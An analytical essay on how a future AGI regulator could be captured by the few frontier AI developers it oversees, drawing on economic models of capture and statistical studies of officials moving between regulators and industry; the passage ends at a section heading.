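# Industry capture of an AGI regulator when a few developers hold most of the expertise

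## What regulatory capture is and why AI expertise raises the question

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. The worry is nearly as old as federal regulation in the United States. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, quote an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, to a railroad president. Olney advised him not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, which supervised the railroads. He wrote that the commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision, that the supervision was almost entirely nominal, and that the commission would increasingly take the railroads' view of things as it grew older. In 1971 the economist George Stigler developed a general theory of capture, and capture has since become a common explanation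 for disasters from bank collapses to oil spills.

The same worry applies to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual work. An AGI authority would be a public body with binding power over the development or release of the most capable general-purpose AI systems. No such authority exists yet, though the US has a government testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Britain has the AI Security Institute. An AGI authority would regulate a handful of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, and would have to hire from those companies and learn from them.

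### How an industry gains its hold

The crudest route is material capture, which works through rewards and threats. For example, a restaurant inspector might overlook a dirty kitchen because the chain that owns it has hinted at a job. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, lists the usual channels besides bribery: an agency may depend on the regulated firms for its funds, firms may support legislators who then pressure the agency, and officials may want better-paid work in the industry. An official who wants to act may also hold back because a firm threatens a lawsuit or a political fight.

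Information capture occurs when an industry controls the facts and analysis on which its regulator depends. For example, an honest inspector can still go wrong if the restaurant keeps the only record of its refrigerator's temperature. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, used the term more narrowly, to describe firms overwhelming an agency with submissions. US agencies must consider every submission they receive when they write a rule, and nothing obliges the senders to be brief. A well-financed firm can therefore send letters, technical comments, petitions and notices of appeal until the staff can barely keep up and poorer groups drop out. The broader sense also covers firms that disclose too little. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel's policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, applies the term to AI companies that share only selected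 evidence.

Cultural capture can happen without payment, even when the regulator has the facts it needs. A restaurant inspector who trained as a chef and still drinks with chefs may come to find the hygiene code as fussy as they do. Kwak traces this influence to group identity, deference to people of higher status, and social ties. In one of his examples, from 2010, staff of the new US consumer finance bureau visited a large financial institution. A company executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but turned out to work for the bank's regular government supervisor.

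The laboratory evidence for the psychology behind this is fairly solid. When experimenters sort people into arbitrary groups, they give more money to members of their own group and trust them more. It is much harder to establish whether such effects decide real regulatory questions. Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that they do, because an official who shares the industry's view can always point to respectable reasons for holding it.

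### Strong and weak capture

Capture comes in degrees, and the degree determines the remedy. Carpenter and Moss call capture strong when the public would be better off with no regulation of the activity, or with an entirely new policy and agency. They call it weak when industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation but the public still gains from it. Suppose a testing regime would be worth 100 to the public without interference. If industry pressure cuts that to 40, the capture is weak. If the regime ends up doing the public more harm than good, the capture is strong.

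The degree of capture here depends on how the rules affect the public, not on the officials' loyalty. An agency could act entirely for the industry's benefit and still be only weakly captured if its rules happened to leave the public better off than no rules would. An AGI authority that checked only for dangers that the developers it regulates also wanted to avoid might be an example.

Later in the same volume, Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is far less common than weak capture, and that perhaps every regulatory system has some weak capture. This is a judgement based on case studies, mostly of American agencies, and none of those agencies faced as large a knowledge gap as a regulator of frontier developers would. Still, the distinction is useful because people often conclude that an agency should be abolished just because industry influences it, whereas weak capture is a reason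 to repair the agency.

### Telling capture from honest agreement

Regulators and firms sometimes agree because the firms are right. Reiss (2014) objects to calling a close relationship between the two "capture", because doing so prejudges the relationship as bad and obscures what a regulator gains from industry's knowledge. Carpenter and Moss keep the word but set a demanding standard for using it. By their standard, anyone who alleges capture should define the public interest in terms that evidence or argument could overturn, then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. They should also show that the industry intended this shift and acted on that intention effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

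Most accusations of capture skip the last step and rely on outcomes or motives. An outcome that pleases industry proves little, because every rule shifts money from someone to someone else. Carpenter and Moss take the example of US limits on cotton dust in factories. Once the large firms had complied, they stopped asking for changes, and the economist Kip Viscusi inferred that they now valued the limits as a barrier against newcomers. The limits could also have survived because American institutions make any law hard to change, or because the public liked them. Olney's letter is also weak evidence, because it records what one railroad lawyer predicted, not what the commission went on to do.

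A dispute over credit card fees shows how hard it is to meet the test for capture. In the 1990s a Californian customer sued Citibank over late fees that she said broke state law. During the case, the federal regulator of national banks proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest, which meant that the fees were subject only to the law of South Dakota, where the bank had placed its card business. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and Citibank won. This looks like capture, and Kwak is suspicious of it, but he grants that freeing banks from fifty sets of fee limits might have made credit cheaper, and that the regulator might simply have read the statute that way. The case therefore doesn't establish that the rule harmed the public or that the industry's influence produced it.

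An AGI authority would face the same ambiguity at every approval. If it cleared a model the developer was eager to sell, it might have yielded to pressure, or the model might be safe enough to release. Only a standard set beforehand and a record of what the developer did to influence the decision would help an outsider tell which.

Carpenter and Moss accept that their test will miss some real capture. It will mainly miss the two subtler forms. Wagner holds that a flood of information can tilt a rule towards the best-resourced parties even when none of them is trying to manipulate anybody, and Kwak says that cultural influence need not amount to capture on the strict definition. An AGI authority could therefore err in the developers' favour for years without meeting the test, merely because it knew only what they knew and thought as they did. The public would lose as much as if the test had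 been met, so evidence about how far regulators depend on firms matters alongside evidence about what firms intend.

### Why strict rules are no proof of independence

Capture can occur where rules are strict as well as where they are lax. The early theorists worried about industries that want regulation because it keeps competitors out. The standard example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry into the US airline business until Congress abolished it. Carpenter and Moss think it comes closer than any other American case to passing their full test for capture, though even there they find it hard to prove industry action and intent.

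A captured AI regulator might demand safety work so expensive that only the existing frontier developers could afford it. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, expects technology-specific law in general to entrench incumbents in a similar way, because they are the best organised of the interested parties and so shape the rules meant to restrain them. He would rather leave AI to the ordinary law of fraud, contract and injury, as judges develop it case by case.

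An industry can also use its influence to remove rules. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture: firms get requirements softened, or enforcement dropped, without public support or a good case for doing so. They consider it the more typical worry of recent decades, and suggest this is because all firms in an industry can agree on wanting lower costs, whereas a barrier to entry helps some of them and hurts others. This reasoning may hold less well with only a few frontier developers, since most of the firms that a barrier would hurt might have little influence over the regulator. An AGI authority could plausibly be captured in either way, so the strictness of its rules would not show whose interests it served.

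### What an AGI authority would need from developers

Before a model is released, the authority would have to judge what it can do, such as whether it could help someone make a pathogen or break into a power grid. It would also have to judge whether the developer's safeguards hold up against determined misuse, and whether the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. If the authority also regulated development, it would have to decide whether a training run should go ahead, which means forecasting the abilities of a system that does not exist yet.

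Such judgements require people who have built comparable models, enough computing power to run demanding tests, access to the model before release, and the results of the developer's own testing. Frontier developers have all of these as a by-product of their business. Their staff learned by training the models, their data centres run the experiments, and the unreleased models are on their servers. Von Knebel says the necessary expertise lies almost entirely within the companies to be regulated, though he offers this as a description of the field, not a count of researchers.

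The available figures mostly measure models rather than expertise, but they also suggest that a few developers dominate. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, reports that industry accounts for over 90% of notable AI models and that frontier development is increasingly concentrated in a few organisations. The computing power used for notable models has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a pace that few public budgets could match. Developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, size, data volume or training time of several of their largest systems, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* chapter. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on what they make public, fell from 58 to 40, according to Fudan University.

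A statute could force developers to show an authority information they withhold from the public, but it could not so easily provide officials able to interpret that information. Von Knebel reports that public bodies struggle to recruit specialists because private firms pay more. The pay gap keeps experts out of government and makes a later job with a developer attractive to those who do join.

Some AI expertise is available outside the developers. The number of new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada rose 22% between 2022 and 2024, and the new graduates took jobs in academia rather than industry, according to Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026 (9th edition)* (2026), a summary of the Stanford survey. Universities could therefore supply an authority with people who understand machine learning and are independent of the developers. However, these recruits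 would mostly lack experience with the largest unreleased systems, which is where the authority would most need their help.

### Insulation from elected officials

One traditional answer to capture is insulation, the legal features that keep elected officials from directing an agency. *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)* (Datla and Revesz, 2013) surveys seven in US law: protection from removal without cause for the agency's heads, fixed terms, a board instead of a single head, a required balance of parties on the board, and authority to conduct lawsuits, to send budgets and proposals directly to Congress, and to decide cases. Rachel Barkow, in the Texas Law Review (2010), adds the agency's source of funding. No single feature is common to every agency that people call independent, so insulation, like capture, is a matter of degree.

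The best known of these features, protection from dismissal without cause, has become much harder to use in the United States. In June 2026 the Supreme Court voted six to three to overturn a 1935 precedent and uphold the president's dismissal of a Federal Trade Commission member without cause, as NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported. The ruling made an exception for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Supreme Court backs Trump purge of regulatory agencies* (2026). An American AGI authority would have to rely on the other features for insulation unless it won a similar exception.

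Scholars disagree about whether a regulator should be insulated from elected officials. Barkow explains that legislators often insulate an agency because they fear capture. Well-financed interests can outspend the general public in ordinary politics, and distance from politicians should reduce that advantage. But Datla and Revesz recount that by the 1960s the independent agencies were visibly suffering from capture too, and that reformers then proposed more presidential control as the cure. The same disagreement applies to an AGI regulator, which would depend unusually heavily on the firms it oversees. How likely is it to end up serving those firms, and would insulating it from elected officials make that more or less likely?

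## Formal models of capture when the industry holds the knowledge

Economists have tried to derive capture from ordinary motives, without assuming that anyone is unusually corrupt. Their models show which conditions would produce capture, and which remedies should work if those conditions hold. They can't establish how likely an AGI regulator is to be captured, because nobody has measured the relevant quantities for such a body.

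### Concentrated gains and scattered costs

Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) starts from the government's power to compel. An industry can use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. In return it must offer a political party votes and resources, such as campaign money, a businessman's time as a fundraiser or jobs for party workers.

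The public rarely stops such a bargain, because resisting it isn't worth any one person's trouble. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule gives five companies $100 million each and costs 250 million citizens $4 each. The public loses $1 billion and the companies gain $500 million. Each company has good reason to hire lobbyists, but just learning about the rule would take more than $4 worth of a citizen's time. According to ProMarket (2021), an economics publication based at the University of Chicago, Stigler took this point from Mancur Olson, who argued that small, compact groups organise more easily. Stigler concluded that, in general, industries acquire regulation and it works mainly for their benefit.

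He tested the idea on American states' weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s, when the railroads wanted to hold trucking back. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where the average rail journey was long (so that trucks competed less with trains), and where the roads were good. These three factors explained about half of the variation between states in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. A second test, on the licensing of occupations, gave weaker results, and more than half of its estimates were statistically insignificant.

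The trucking evidence supports a more modest claim than Stigler's conclusion. Organised interests clearly shaped the limits, but trucking, the regulated industry, lost. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, considered the economists' version of capture the most promising theory available but found significant weaknesses in its reasoning and evidence. A ProMarket essay for the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's article also lists overclaiming first among the article's faults.

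Sam Peltzman generalised the theory in 1976 by letting the regulator weigh the industry's interests against consumers'. In his model, the regulator sets a price to win as much political support as possible. Support grows with the industry's profit but falls as the price rises, because consumers object. At the price a monopolist would choose, profit is at its peak, so a slight cut costs the industry almost nothing and pleases consumers. At the competitive price, the industry earns no excess profit, and a small increase may gain more support from the industry than it loses among consumers. The regulator therefore chooses a price in between, where another small increase would lose as much support as it gained.

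For an AGI authority, the length of safety testing could replace the price in Peltzman's model. The model then predicts more testing than developers want but less than a well-informed public would choose, with the amount moving closer to the public's choice after an accident. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman accepts that a safety rule can do good overall and still favour large firms, as when the US drug regulator demands costly proof that a new medicine works.

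Stigler's and Peltzman's models both assume that regulators, unlike voters, understand what they are giving away. They therefore leave out the problem that makes AI unusual, which is that the regulator may lack that understanding.

### What it costs to keep an official honest

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, a 1988 working paper by Laffont and Tirole that appeared in a journal in 1991, centres on the knowledge gap. Its model has a firm, an agency that supervises it, and a Congress that makes the rules and pays the firm's costs. The firm is either cheap or expensive to run, and only the firm knows which. For example, the work might cost $60 million at a cheap firm and $100 million at an expensive one. Congress needs the work done either way, so it must offer terms that an expensive firm could accept. A cheap firm can then pose as an expensive one and keep up to $40 million. Economists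 call this gain an information rent, denoted here by R.

The agency investigates and sometimes finds proof that the firm's costs are low. It can hide this proof but can't forge any. If the proof reaches Congress, the firm loses R, so it would spend up to R to get the agency to report that it found nothing.

Paying an official is difficult, however, because cash is illegal, a job has to wait until she leaves, and lavish hospitality is usually worth less to her than it costs the firm. Laffont and Tirole therefore assume that giving the official $1 worth of benefit costs the firm $(1 + λ), where λ measures the difficulty. A firm willing to spend R can then give her a benefit worth kR, where k = 1/(1 + λ). To make honest reporting pay at least as well, Congress has to offer her a reward of at least kR for producing the evidence. A higher flat salary makes no difference in the model, because she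 receives it whatever she reports.

Congress can also make R smaller, which reduces the reward it has to pay. In the model, it does so by shifting from a fixed price towards reimbursing the firm's actual costs. The firm then gains less from hiding its costs, but also has less reason to cut them. The best policy combines the reward with a smaller R than Congress would choose if nobody could influence officials.

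Nobody pays a bribe under this policy, because the reward makes bribery pointless. But because bribery is possible, the public must still fund the rewards and accept clumsier rules. Finding no improper payments at an agency therefore would not show that the industry's power was harmless.

The same arithmetic applies to the release of an AI model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer expects a new model to earn $100 million a month. An official finds evidence that the model's safeguards fail, and repairing them would delay the release by three months. Avoiding the delay is worth $300 million to the developer, so R is $300 million. Suppose also that laws against bribery work so well that only one cent of every dollar the developer spends on influence benefits the official, so k is 0.01. Hiding the evidence is still worth $3 million to her, or fifteen years' pay on a salary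 of $200,000. The favour would be worth less than a year's salary only if k fell below 1 in 1,500.

| Share of each dollar that benefits the official (k) | Reward needed if the delay costs $300 million | Reward needed if the delay costs $30 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $30 million | $3 million |
| 1% | $3 million | $300,000 |
| 0.1% | $300,000 | $30,000 |

A government is unlikely to pay a safety tester a $3 million bonus, so an AGI authority would probably have to reduce what the developer gains from hiding a bad result. It could let the developer sell the model to a few vetted customers during the repairs, which might cut the cost of the delay to $30 million, though those customers would be using a model with known faults. It could also make every model wait three months whatever the tests found. Hiding a bad result would then no longer bring the release forward, but safe models would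 wait as long as dangerous ones.

Another option is to change what happens when the official reports nothing. Laffont and Tirole consider a Congress that refuses to let a high-cost firm operate. A low-cost firm then gains nothing by posing as a high-cost one, and they find that this policy becomes more attractive as interest groups grow more powerful. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to block every release until the authority had evidence that the model was safe. An official could then not help the developer by hiding a bad result, because a model with no report would also stay off the market.

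The example assumes that only one official knows the test result. If ten people knew it, the developer would have to satisfy all ten, and a tenth of the reward would keep each of them honest. The risk of exposure would also rise, which would lower k. Sharing test results widely inside an authority would therefore be a cheap protection, though it would make the developer's secrets harder to keep.

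Restrictions on later employment are another way to lower k. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, find that it is usually more efficient to make a ban on industry jobs depend on what the regulator reported than to ban all officials. An AGI authority might bar an official from joining a developer whose model she had cleared, but let her join one whose model she had blocked. This rule would deter fewer recruits than a general ban.

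Laffont and Tirole's results depend heavily on the assumption that officials can't forge evidence. A record of an AI model giving working instructions for a weapon nearly meets this assumption, but officials rewarded for bad news would be tempted to exaggerate a judgement that the AI model might behave differently outside the laboratory. In a variant where nobody can prove a claim, Laffont and Tirole find that the best policy may even allow some side payments. They also assume that Congress serves the public, which they admit is an oversimplification. Models of political control drop this assumption.

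When capture is modeled as collusion between the agency and the industry, the cost of preventing it is proportional to the chance that the agency discovers the truth. An agency that never discovers anything isn't worth bribing, and an AGI authority could easily start out as that kind of agency.

### When only the firm can teach the regulator

Nolan McCarty's *Complexity, capacity, and capture*, a chapter in Carpenter and Moss's edited volume, deals with regulators who struggle to understand an industry without its help. Even without bribes, he argues, a regulator that can learn only from the firm may rationally defer to it, despite knowing that the firm is biased.

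Suppose, using invented numbers, that the right amount of testing for a new model is between 0 and 12 weeks, with every length equally likely, and only the developer knows the answer. An official who always orders six weeks will be wrong by three weeks on average. If she lets the developer choose, the developer will choose a period that is two weeks too short. She therefore makes smaller mistakes by accepting the developer's figure, even though she knows it is too low. She can't fix this by adding two weeks, because a developer that expected this would ask for four weeks too few.

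Greater complexity makes deference more attractive. If the right answer could lie anywhere between 0 and 24 weeks, the official's own guess would be wrong by six weeks on average, and she would do better to accept any figure less than six weeks too low. The public would be better off than if she guessed, so this is weak capture at most on Carpenter and Moss's definition. The public would still be worse off than with an official who could work out the answer herself.

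The example also suggests that an authority can know less than the developer as long as its own errors are smaller than the developer's bias. If its own tests narrowed the range to four weeks, its average error would fall to one week, and it would have no reason to accept a figure that was two weeks too low. Getting its errors that low is a more achievable aim than matching a frontier developer's staff and computers, though nobody knows how large the errors or the bias would be in practice.

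McCarty wrote about financial reform after the 2008 crisis, when some reformers wanted to break up large banks or tax financial transactions and others wanted to keep the industry's structure and strengthen the agencies. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 mostly took the second course, which can work only if the agencies learn what they need to know. Mark Calabria, a financial policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, would simplify the rules instead, so that regulators depend less on industry to explain them. A simple rule for AI might limit the computing power used in a training run. Officials could check this fairly easily, but it would be a crude measure of danger.

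Wagner describes the opposite problem, a regulator with more information than it can use. Her argument has no equations but, like the models, is based on incentives. American courts generally hear an objection to a rule only from parties that raised it while the agency was writing the rule, and they give little weight to vague objections. Lawyers therefore submit every objection they can think of, with supporting documents. Courts also overturn rules for too little explanation but not for too much, so the agency answers at similar length. In 1979 a federal appeals court complained that one record of more than 10,000 pages was a "sump" for unfiltered material.

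Public interest groups may drop out partway through a rulemaking, once they can no longer justify the expense to their donors. The agency's staff then get evidence and threats to sue only from the industry. Wagner expects this pressure to affect some of their choices, though she doesn't think they give in on every point. Even committed officials may be relieved when the industry drafts a rule, because that brings the process closer to its end.

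Wagner's account applies better to an authority that writes general rules than to one that approves models one at a time. But she observes that when the US Environmental Protection Agency licenses products, often only the manufacturer takes part. An AGI authority deciding on a single model would probably also hear mainly from the model's developer, even if the submission was short.

Several of her remedies would suit either kind of authority, including page limits, official advocates for the public, and judges who look harder at a rule when poorer groups could not afford to take part in making it. She also proposes that a small team of agency staff draft each rule before hearing from companies, agency lawyers or political appointees. At an AGI authority, this team would need its own knowledge of frontier models, or it would be guessing like the official in the testing example.

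### How influence grows with time

In 1955 the political scientist Marver Bernstein argued that regulatory agencies pass through a life cycle. A scandal or disaster leads to a new law, and the young agency starts work with energy and public support. Then public attention moves elsewhere, and soon only the industry deals with the agency every week. The agency comes to value good relations with the industry, and in old age mainly protects the existing firms. Bernstein thought that independence from the president made this decline worse, because it left the agency without political allies.

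Martimort (1999), in *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies*, modelled the idea mathematically, with capture arising from repeated dealings between an interest group and an agency. Repetition matters because a company can't sign an enforceable contract to reward an official. Suppose, in another invented example, that each year's favour is worth $10 million to a company and the promised reward for it costs $4 million. A company that needed only one favour would take it and break the promise. A company that expected to need a favour every year would lose a net $6 million in each later year by cheating. It would keep its word if it valued a dollar next year at 40 cents or more today.

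In Laffont and Tirole's terms, k can rise as the two sides learn to rely on each other. Martimort links the cost of such side deals to the design of the regulatory institutions, so the drift towards industry isn't inevitable. The outcome also depends on how patient the politicians, the regulator and the firm are, and on what each knows. An AGI authority could keep relationships short by reassigning its staff to different developers every year or two, but an authority with few experts might not be able to do without the familiarity they would lose.

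Bernstein attributes an agency's drift toward capture to fading public attention, while Martimort attributes it to the lengthening relationship between regulator and firm. Martimort's mechanism looks like the greater danger for an AGI authority. Public interest in AI may well stay high if new models keep causing alarm, but the same few developers would come back for approval with every release.

### Where the predictions differ

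These theories disagree about some obvious remedies. In McCarty's model, hiring more experts makes the regulator less deferential. In Laffont and Tirole's model, it also gives officials more evidence of the kind a firm would pay to hide, so rewards cost more, although the public still gains overall. The theories disagree more about openness. Stigler expected easier access to information to help voters resist an industry, whereas Wagner argues that open procedures without limits on submissions favour whoever can submit the most.

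If Stigler is right, an AGI authority would serve the developers from its first day, because they would have helped obtain the law that created it. Bernstein would instead expect it to begin as a demanding regulator.

The theories also make different assumptions about motives. In Stigler's and Peltzman's models, politicians want support, and in Laffont and Tirole's and Martimort's, officials respond to money and favours. McCarty and Wagner allow for officials who want to do the right thing but can't find out what it is, or can't keep up. None of these theories easily accounts for officials who sincerely share the industry's beliefs, which Kwak described as cultural capture.

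Suppose that the official who finds the faulty safeguards used to work for a developer and believes that a three-month delay would do more harm than the fault. The developer has offered her nothing, so a reward would have no favour to outbid. She reports the result as minor because she thinks it is, so she isn't hiding evidence. Unlike McCarty's official, who knows that the developer's figure is too low, she thinks it is about right.

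An economist could model the examiner by giving her a lower initial estimate of the risk. The model would reproduce her decisions, but it would not explain where the estimate came from or establish whether she was wrong. A bonus for reporting faults might make her report more of them, but it would not change what she thinks a fault is. A second examiner who had never worked for a developer might help more, if the authority could find one who understood the tests.

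## Statistical studies of officials who move between regulator and industry

Some officials come from the industry they regulate, and others hope to join it. Economists and political scientists have tracked tens of thousands of these careers and sometimes matched them to the decisions each official made in office. Their studies cover patents, banking, fraud cases and nursing homes, but not AI.

### Why an official might be lenient or strict

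An official who wants a better-paid job might be lenient with the firms that could offer her one. Economists call this a quid pro quo, though it needs no explicit bargain if both sides know how such careers usually go.

An official who hopes to work in industry might also enforce the rules more strictly. Firms need people who understand the rules, and enforcing them well shows that she does. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) call this the human capital hypothesis in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*. Strictness could also create more jobs for former officials, since firms spend more on people who can deal with an agency when its requirements are more demanding. Zheng calls this market expansion in *The revolving door*. An official with this motive might write rules that are more complicated than the public needs.

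People who arrive from industry may know things that the agency can't easily learn, such as where a firm is likely to hide a problem, but they may also remain loyal to the industry.

One official could fit all of these accounts. She might use what she learned in industry to be strict with most firms while being lenient with the one she hopes to join.

### Favours to particular employers

The best evidence of favouritism comes from the US patent office, where examiners decide whether to grant patents. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) covers just over a million decisions from 2001 to 2015. Examiners who later joined law firms that file applications for inventors had approved applications from their future employers 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points more often than those from other firms. The overall approval rate was 63%.

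The patent office assigns applications roughly at random within each specialist unit, so an examiner couldn't simply have picked the easy ones. Tabakovic and Wollmann also compared each examiner's treatment of her future employer with her treatment of other firms. The gap therefore doesn't arise merely because generous examiners are more likely to leave.

Examiners who left for a firm had also favoured other firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer, even though those firms never hired them. The gap was 5 percentage points with the fullest set of controls. Admiration for the eventual employer's work, which might have led an examiner both to approve its applications and to join it, would not by itself explain this gap. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners. Leavers were also lenient towards firms near their old universities, where they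 were more likely to want to live, while examiners who stayed at the office were not.

The leniency seems to have let weaker inventions through. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that tacit understandings or social norms could produce the same results as explicit deals. They also can't tell whether the hope of a law firm job made examiners work harder, which might offset some of the harm.

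Credit-rating analysts are in a similar position, although they work for private companies. They judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the firms they rate sometimes hire them. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared analysts' ratings with those from other agencies. Before changing jobs, analysts gave inflated ratings to their future employers but not to the other firms they rated. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the effect as modest, at roughly a tenth of the standard deviation in ratings. They also question how well such results apply to government staff, who face no market discipline.

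Kempf (2020), in *The job rating game*, studied ratings of securities built from pools of loans and found that investment banks were more likely to hire accurate analysts. On average, the analysts who moved to banks rated their future employers' securities about as well as other analysts did. But ProMarket reported that their performance on those securities began to decline during their last year at Moody's, the rating agency. The prospect of a bank job may therefore have encouraged analysts to rate accurately for most of their time at the agency, but to favour their future employers near the end.

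### Officials' overall strictness

deHaan and colleagues found more reassuring results at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the financial markets. They traced 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false company accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers later joined private law firms. When a case produced any damages at all, these lawyers tended to win more than their colleagues did.

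The difference was clearest among lawyers who joined law firms that often defended companies against the SEC. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile for such defense work, rather than the median, was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive. But on some measures, enforcement was weaker when the lawyers worked in Washington, close to the agency's leaders, or later joined law firms with many former SEC staff.

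The SEC doesn't release data on companies it investigated but never charged, so deHaan and colleagues could study lawyers' behaviour only after a case had begun. An official who wanted to do a firm a favour might well do it earlier, by dropping the investigation. The study also uses a lawyer's later employer to measure her incentives and damages to measure her toughness, and both choices are debatable. Hayes (2015) examines them in *Discussion of "The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes"*.

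*From Prosecutor to Partner* (Miller and Curry, 2026) found evidence of the opposite among lawyers. The study followed 1,053 federal prosecutors who handled criminal cases against companies between 2001 and mid-2025. It counted an outcome as lenient if the company avoided both a guilty plea and a trial, for example through an agreement not to prosecute. Prosecutors who later left for private practice reached such outcomes in 37% of cases, compared with 30% for the others. Those who left also imposed fines that were an estimated $28,500 smaller. The leniency was clearest when a large law firm, the most coveted kind of employer, represented the company.

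Prosecutors don't receive cases at random, and Miller and Curry make no causal claim. People who leave for private practice might simply have a milder view of corporate crime. Miller and Curry tried to allow for this by using law school rank, experience and other characteristics to predict who would leave, and the gap remained. But none of those characteristics measures a prosecutor's opinions.

The departing SEC lawyers looked tougher and the departing prosecutors softer, although both groups left for similar employers. This may be partly because the researchers observed them at different stages. The prosecutors who left differed mainly in how often they agreed not to prosecute, whereas the SEC data cover only what happened after the agency had sued. The difference in stage doesn't explain everything, because the departing SEC lawyers also won more money and the departing prosecutors won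 less.

In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) collected 34,064 career histories from a professional networking site. They reasoned that if officials were lenient in order to get industry jobs, fewer of them should move to the private sector when their agency was issuing many severe orders against banks. But departures rose slightly during those periods, and arrivals from the private sector rose much more. This pattern fits what they call regulatory schooling, in which people join an agency to learn its rules and later sell that knowledge.

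Lucca and colleagues didn't link individual officials to individual decisions, so their figures wouldn't show it if an examiner spared the bank she hoped to join while her agency issued many orders. They describe their test as somewhat naive and say it can't rule out distortions at a finer level.

The figures on length of service are more reliable, and they matter for any agency that needs scarce experts. The median stay was six years, and officials with advanced degrees stayed about two years less than others. About 88% of officials who started in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later.

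*Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin and Wang, 2024) covers the heads of 50 US federal agencies between 2000 and 2022. About 69% had worked in the private sector before their appointment, and 64% went there afterwards. Agencies under heads who had moved between the sectors took 53% more enforcement actions a year, after allowing for differences between agencies and between years. These agencies' rules were also 45% to 60% more likely to be more complex than average, which fits the idea that officials increase the demand for their own knowledge.

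Presidents choose agency heads, though, and one who wants an active agency may pick someone with business experience. The total value of penalties was 486% higher under heads with business experience, a gap so wide that a few very large cases might account for much of it. An active agency could also still be lenient with a company it favours.

### Officials who arrive from industry

In *In and Out of the Revolving Door*, Makkai and Braithwaite (1992) used data from Australian nursing home inspectors to separate the effects of officials' past jobs from those of their career ambitions. They identified three forms of capture: identifying with the industry, sympathising with the problems that homes faced in meeting standards, and a lack of toughness. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to be less tough. Those who hoped for a future industry job were more likely to identify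 with the industry and sympathise with the homes' problems.

These results concern attitudes, and an inspector who sympathises with a home might still fail it. But they suggest that an agency that stops its officials from taking industry jobs could still have a problem with officials it hired from industry.

Research on SEC accountants comes closer to measuring an effect on decisions. The accountants review companies' financial statements, and many used to work for the private firms that audit those statements. Toynbee's *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* reports that a former Deloitte accountant is less likely to spot an error in a company's statements if Deloitte audited them, even when the accountant has no financial stake in or continuing relationship with Deloitte or the company. The effect fades over several years in government. This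 pattern is consistent with cultural capture, but the accountant might also miss errors because she learned the same methods as the auditor and so has the same blind spots.

In the study of SEC enforcement lawyers, those who had come from private law firms got much the same results as their colleagues, though this part of the analysis covered only 195 lawyer-case pairs.

Recruitment from one side of an industry may narrow an agency's outlook. ProMarket described a search for SEC enforcement lawyers who had moved to or from firms that sue companies on behalf of shareholders. None of the lawyers it identified in the enforcement division in 2015 had left for that kind of work, and only five of those it identified in 2019 had done it before. An AGI authority could develop a similar imbalance if it hired from developers but rarely from their critics.

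The studies provide little evidence on whether industry recruits make an agency better informed. The SEC accountants presumably brought useful knowledge, but the reported result covers only the errors they missed. Duchin and Wang's active agency heads are the most favourable evidence, but they might have been active for reasons other than being better informed. The case for hiring from industry rests more on theory and common sense than on measured results.

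### What firms gain from hiring former officials

Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, found that financial firms became less risky in the quarter after hiring a former official, and did more to manage their risks. If the hires were mainly a reward for leniency, they might not have brought these changes. The effect was strongest for hires from the agencies that monitor such risks directly. A firm's share price rose by 0.6% more than the industry average on the day it announced such a hire, according to the journal's summary.

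Both results suggest that firms were paying for skill. But a firm that had already decided to be more careful might hire a former regulator to help, in which case the hire didn't cause the change. The results also don't show how the person behaved in office.

Former officials may also be valuable for whom they know. When the SEC questions a company's filings, the company sometimes has to amend them. *The SEC Revolving Door and Comment Letters* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) reports that companies using former SEC lawyers had about 32% lower odds of amending than companies using other lawyers. The result came from lawyers who had left the agency recently and would have had more friends still working there, which suggests that better legal argument was not the only reason.

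### Why the results conflict

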